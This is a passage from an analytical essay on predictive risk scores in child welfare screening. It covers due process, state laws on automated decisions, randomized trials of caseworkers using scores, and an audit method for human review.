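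| Correction | Recalculate the score after a change | Decide whether the record is wrong |
| Reason code | Name the facts that raised the score most | Explain whether they have anything to do with neglect |
| Hearing | Schedule it and send the notice | Listen, and be willing to change the decision |

The reason codes for the infant whom the invented model gave a probability of about 18% would be "two earlier referrals" and "child under one". If one referral belonged to a different family with the same surname, correcting the error would lower the probability to about 13%. The mother would need the list of inputs to find that error, and reconstructing the old score would require the log.

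The Allegheny tool seems to be weakest at correcting data. The MacArthur Foundation, summarizing work by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, says the tool had no way to amend past data.

A reason code such as "two earlier referrals" explains why the score is high, but not why anyone should think this child is in danger, so it also isn't a reason in the legal sense. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about cutting off welfare payments, the Supreme Court required an impartial decision maker who relies on the evidence at the hearing and gives reasons for the result. A program could record a mother's explanation and even recalculate the score from it, but someone with authority over the case must still consider what she said. An agency that encodes this part of due process loses it, however good the log is.

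### State laws on automated decisions

Some state laws passed in 2025 apply to child welfare agencies because they cover government use of AI in general. Texas, which has one of the new federal grants, passed two such laws. Senate Bill 1964 sets extra duties for systems meant to make important decisions about government services or to be a "controlling factor" in them. An agency could argue that the law doesn't cover a hotline score because the score is only advice. That argument would be weaker if the score triggers a default decision.

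Texas's House Bill 149, in force since January 1, 2026, restricts government "social scores" based on people's behavior or personal characteristics. One provision prohibits such scores from leading to unfavorable treatment in a setting unrelated to where the behavior took place. A lawyer might argue that this covers a mother whose old jail term leads to an investigation of her parenting. The state would probably answer that the jail term is related because it helps predict removal. The mother could not sue under the law herself, since only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

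Montana's House Bill 178 covers both state and local government and requires a responsible person to review certain AI recommendations. A supervisor who approves each screening decision might meet that requirement without the parent knowing about it. Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 focuses on disclosure and applies even when AI only helps produce material that informs a decision about a citizen. But if an agency met such a duty with a general notice on its website, a parent would learn that the agency uses a model, but not what her score was or which records produced it.

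## What caseworkers do with the scores

When critics object that a score leaves out part of the law, agencies usually answer that a person makes the decision. Erin Dalton of Allegheny County conceded to StateScoop that the county's data contain biases, but said that workers who have the tools make less biased decisions than they would on "gut alone". Human review could make up for what a score omits. For example, a score with no equivalent of the poverty exclusion does little harm if the screener asks why there was no food in the home and acts on the reply. But this works only if workers know the missing facts, apply the legal test to them and feel free to disagree with the score.

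### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence comes from *Better Together?*, a trial that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large Colorado county. There, a team of about five social workers reviews most reports the next weekday morning. Someone reads out the caller's account, others look up the family's history, and the team talks until everyone agrees whether to investigate or close the report. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams could see risk scores only for randomly chosen households. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The sample was 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

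The score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked children by their chance of entering foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at the bottom to 48% at the top. It summarized records that workers could nearly always look up themselves, and it used nothing from the new report. The county taught workers that the law could override the score in either direction. State law requires an investigation of a clear sexual abuse allegation even if the family has no history, and a long history does not justify investigating a new allegation that would not amount to abuse or neglect.

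Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they could see a score. When a score was available, they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of cases. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, including emergency room visits, starting 30 days after the report. They also combined six kinds of visit that often accompany maltreatment into a harm index.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | 90% margin of error |
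|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 | −6.5 to −0.3 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.4 to −0.4 |
| Diagnoses of maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| Children removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −0.9 to +1.5 |

Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the margin of error runs from about 2% to 39%, and an earlier draft put the fall at 29%. The result looks stronger for the worst 1%, a group that includes most of the children whom a doctor had diagnosed as maltreated, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They had planned to analyze the six kinds of visit, but not the index that combines them. They did not build the tool, but their study belongs to a research program led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein,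 who have developed such tools. Overall, the study is good evidence that the score helped children in this county, but weaker evidence of how much it helped.

### How the decisions changed

The chance of an investigation was about the same at every score, with or without the tool, so the teams were not simply investigating the families with the highest scores. With the tool, they picked different families at a given score. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was lower when the score was available, so the teams had apparently become better at recognizing which children were safe. Among children they investigated, the share in whom the investigator discovered an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

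Grimon and Mills think workers were weighing both how much risk a family faced and what another investigation would change. Nearly a third of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so a further visit might have added little. A risk score estimates only the risk, not the effect of a visit. But the researchers inferred the workers' reasoning from the pattern of decisions. Nobody asked the teams to estimate what a visit would achieve, and some of the pattern must come from the law, which makes the current allegation decisive.

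The teams' notes give some idea of what they discussed. When the score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". These changes are small, but they concern who was responsible for the child and whether something had happened recently. Both are elements of the federal definition of abuse and neglect that the Allegheny model distorts or loses.

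The benefits also came almost entirely from harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. A summary of the family's history may have saved the teams some searching and left more time for the new report. If so, a well-organized page of history without a score might have much the same effect. Grimon and Mills could not rule out that seeing any number would have made workers think harder about the past.

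The trial measured children's health using hospital records, which cannot show whether each investigation met Colorado's definition of abuse or neglect. A team could make children safer while investigating some families without legal grounds.

### The results for Black children

Only 170 of the children, or 3.6%, were recorded as Black, and race was missing for 29% of the sample. Without the score, teams investigated Black children in the lower half of the risk range far more often than other children in that half. The gap was 60 percentage points according to the paper's text, but 43 in its regression table. It nearly disappeared when teams had the score.

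An effect that large would be important if it were real, but the estimate rests on very few children. The smallest group compared may have had only 23, so one decision would change its investigation rate by more than four percentage points. The result passed the researchers' main statistical test, but in their preregistered analysis, which used the full 1-to-20 scale, the estimated reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. The 13-point reduction for Black children across all scores could also have been due to chance.

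The harm results are less certain still. The index fell by more for Black children than for others, but the margin of error included a large change in the opposite direction. The samples of Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food stamps were larger, and the estimates for these groups also suggested smaller gaps in harm, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The before-and-after studies in Allegheny County are better evidence on race because they cover many more Black children.

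### Workers compared with the score alone

The researchers could not test decisions made by the score alone, partly because they would have been illegal. Instead they took the children whose scores the teams never saw, and asked what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. For some of these children, the answer is known:

| | Team investigated | Team closed the report |
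|---|---|---|
| Score would investigate | Outcome known | Assume an investigation would have reduced harm |
| Score would close | Assume closing would have done no harm | Outcome known |

The assumption in the bottom left cell favors the score, because some of those children presumably benefited from the visit. For the top right cell, the researchers tried a range of effects. Even with that favorable assumption, relying on the score alone did no better than the teams who had the score, unless an investigation helps far more than seems realistic. The teams' results were slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance. Relying on the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic children and more poor children, without a clear benefit to either group.

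A second comparison helps assess defaults like Allegheny County's. When teams without the score closed reports on children who would have scored 20, those children later suffered nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. A rule requiring an investigation at 20 might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the children scoring 20 whose reports they closed later suffered only about 0.1 standard deviations more harm than average. Those teams were already finding most of the children such a rule is meant to catch, so the rule would probably have added many visits for little gain.

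### What caseworkers say about a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, from soon after the county introduced its tool. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and some teams, chosen at random, could see the score.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores on the scale of 1 to 20 but found little use for those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams discussed only the score. When it matched their decision, they took it as confirmation and moved on. The researchers never heard anyone question a matching score.

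When the score differed from their own judgment, workers usually explained why it must be wrong. They said it relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to certain facts such as alcohol use, or didn't account for the family's present situation. In all the transcripts, a high score changed the team's decision twice. One case involved unexplained cuts and a score of 16, and the other an allegation of sexual abuse and a score of 20.

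Some of these explanations included information that a score leaves out. One worker said that a parent's regular drinking was not enough for an investigation, but that driving the child while drunk would be different. This distinction is close to the causal test in Washington's removal law and the federal rules for Indian children. One team thought a score was too high because the old allegations concerned a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. Another team closed a neglect report that scored 19 because they had heard nothing to suggest that the child was malnourished, and he had soap, even if only in small pieces.

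Workers guessed at other explanations for the scores. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. They had attended a three-hour training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. A worker who wrongly thinks the score already covers an arrest may give the arrest too little weight, or dismiss a high score for a reason that doesn't apply. The transcripts can't show whether the teams were right, because the study did not follow the children.

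Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions, which matches the flat pattern in Grimon and Mills's larger trial. The two studies otherwise seem to disagree about whether the tool had any effect, possibly because the teams saw the score at different points. In Douglas County, the team formed a view before looking at the score, and members could then explain away a surprising score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team saw the score after hearing the report but before deciding, when it could still affect which questions they asked. Nobody has compared the two orders directly.

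Any effect may also wear off. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large western county where, because of a technical limit, only morning teams could see the score. According to its summary, the tool slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and shifted some cases to the gentler assessment track, mostly in the first months. But one passage in the draft reports the opposite effect for low-risk families, and for the period before the tool was introduced, the researchers had no records of which sessions were held in the morning. The study is therefore better evidence that the effects were small than of which effects occurred.

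### The earlier studies in Allegheny County

After Allegheny County's screening tool went live, the county discovered that a technical glitch had been miscalculating some of its inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. Most of the errors were fairly small, though, and an error that agreed with the caller's account would be harder to catch.

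*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) used the same glitch to test whether experienced screeners were better at making up for these errors, and found no evidence that they were. But senior workers were far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when the score and the other facts were similar. Newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of workers who had done the job without it. Child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so after several years a county could have few screeners who have ever made these decisions without the score, which an evaluation from the tool's first year would not show.

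In 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues reported from interviews that Allegheny screeners did not know which facts went into the score and felt pressure from the organization to go along with it. The same year, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of screening decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 under the score alone. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool missed. Because the county never used the score alone, the comparison shows that workers offset some of the score's disparity, but not that the county's gap was fair.

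Chouldechova and colleagues report that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the first version of the tool labeled mandatory. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that supervisors still override the tool's defaults regularly. The defaults therefore do not settle every case, but the override rate cannot show whether anyone thought carefully about the other three-quarters.

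### Removal and termination

Most of this research concerns the decision to open an investigation. The trial by Grimon and Mills was too small to show much about removals. If the score had raised or lowered them by 15%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the change.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomized trial, which fills part of this gap. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors use a score to decide which open cases need a closer look. When supervisors could see the score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care and more of them received services. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

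A score can therefore affect who loses custody of a child even if no judge ever sees it. The fall in later reports is encouraging, but some of it could be because children in foster care are no longer at home to be reported. The result also doesn't show whether the additional removals were necessary, or whether the agency had first made reasonable efforts to avoid them. A supervisor's closer look might uncover real danger, or it might lead an investigator to treat an ambiguous home as dangerous.

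Neither trial tested the use of scores in decisions to terminate parental rights. A good result at the hotline is a poor reason to use a score in those decisions, because the teams in Colorado were choosing which families to visit. They did not have to find a parent unfit by clear and convincing evidence, and a family they wrongly picked could still show the investigator that nothing was wrong.

### What makes discretion real

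A worker can correct a score only with information that the score lacks. In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers had the new allegation, which the model did not use. Grimon and Mills suspect that leaving it out reminded workers that the judgment was theirs. Allegheny County had good reason to add the allegation to the second version of its model, but the change makes it easier for screeners to assume that the score fully accounts for the report. Either way, workers need to know what the score covers, and many in Douglas and Allegheny counties did not.

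They also need time. Teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, and teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills spent about 20. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team has one hour for up to four referrals. On busy days, the lead supervisor decides any remaining referrals alone. Human review in that county can mean a careful discussion among four people or one supervisor clearing a list at the end of a session, and the agency would describe the tool the same way in both cases.

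Workers also should not be penalized for disagreeing with the score. In the trial, workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the tool. Elsewhere, the pressure may come from a supervisor or from the record. A Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". A screener who closes a report that scored 20 also leaves a record that will look terrible if the child is later hurt, while a needless investigation rarely has consequences for the screener. An agency can reduce this imbalance by judging decisions on the facts the worker had and by reviewing needless investigations too.

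Finally, a default should not replace the screener's judgment. If an investigation goes ahead unless someone objects, and objecting means finding a supervisor and writing a justification, a tired screener will let some doubtful cases through. The agency could require the same short written reason for both choices. That would lose some of the consistency that defaults bring, and in Allegheny County the high-risk default seems to have narrowed the racial gap among the families it covers. A compromise is to keep the default but have the screener record whether the allegation meets the state's definition before seeing the score.

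### An audit of human review

An auditor could start by reviewing about a hundred recent decisions to see whether workers apply the legal requirements that the scores leave out. The sample should include high-scoring cases that workers closed, low-scoring cases that they investigated, and cases where the worker's decision matched the score. Matching cases are easy to neglect, but the Douglas County teams stopped asking questions when they agreed with the score.

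| What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Read each report without the score and mark which elements of the legal definition it alleges | Investigations of reports that allege no abuse or neglect |
| Compare the worker's written reason with those elements | Reasons that cite only the score or the family's history |
| Ask workers what the score predicts and which records it uses | Wrong answers, or different answers from each worker |
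| Count overrides by worker, by score and by direction | Almost none, or nearly all toward investigating |
| Measure the time spent on each decision, including on busy days | Approvals in seconds, or one person clearing a backlog |
| Check what happened to workers who overrode the score | Extra paperwork or criticism for overrides alone |

The agency needs to check the written reasons against the case notes, because the two can disagree, as Saxena and colleagues found in Washington State. A high override rate doesn't prove that workers are reviewing the scores well, because workers who ignore the tool will also produce many overrides.

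The most direct test repeats the Allegheny glitch on purpose, using old reports so that no family is affected. Suppose workers read 200 closed reports with the names removed. The screen shows a score of 5 for a random half of the reports and 18 for the rest. For each report, the workers say whether the allegation meets the legal definition and whether they would investigate. The score may reasonably change their decision to investigate, since a family's history can matter when there are too few investigators, but it should not change whether they think the allegation meets the definition. If workers say that 40% of the reports meet the definition when the score is 5 and 65% when it is 18, the score is changing how they read the statute. With 100 reports in each half, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.
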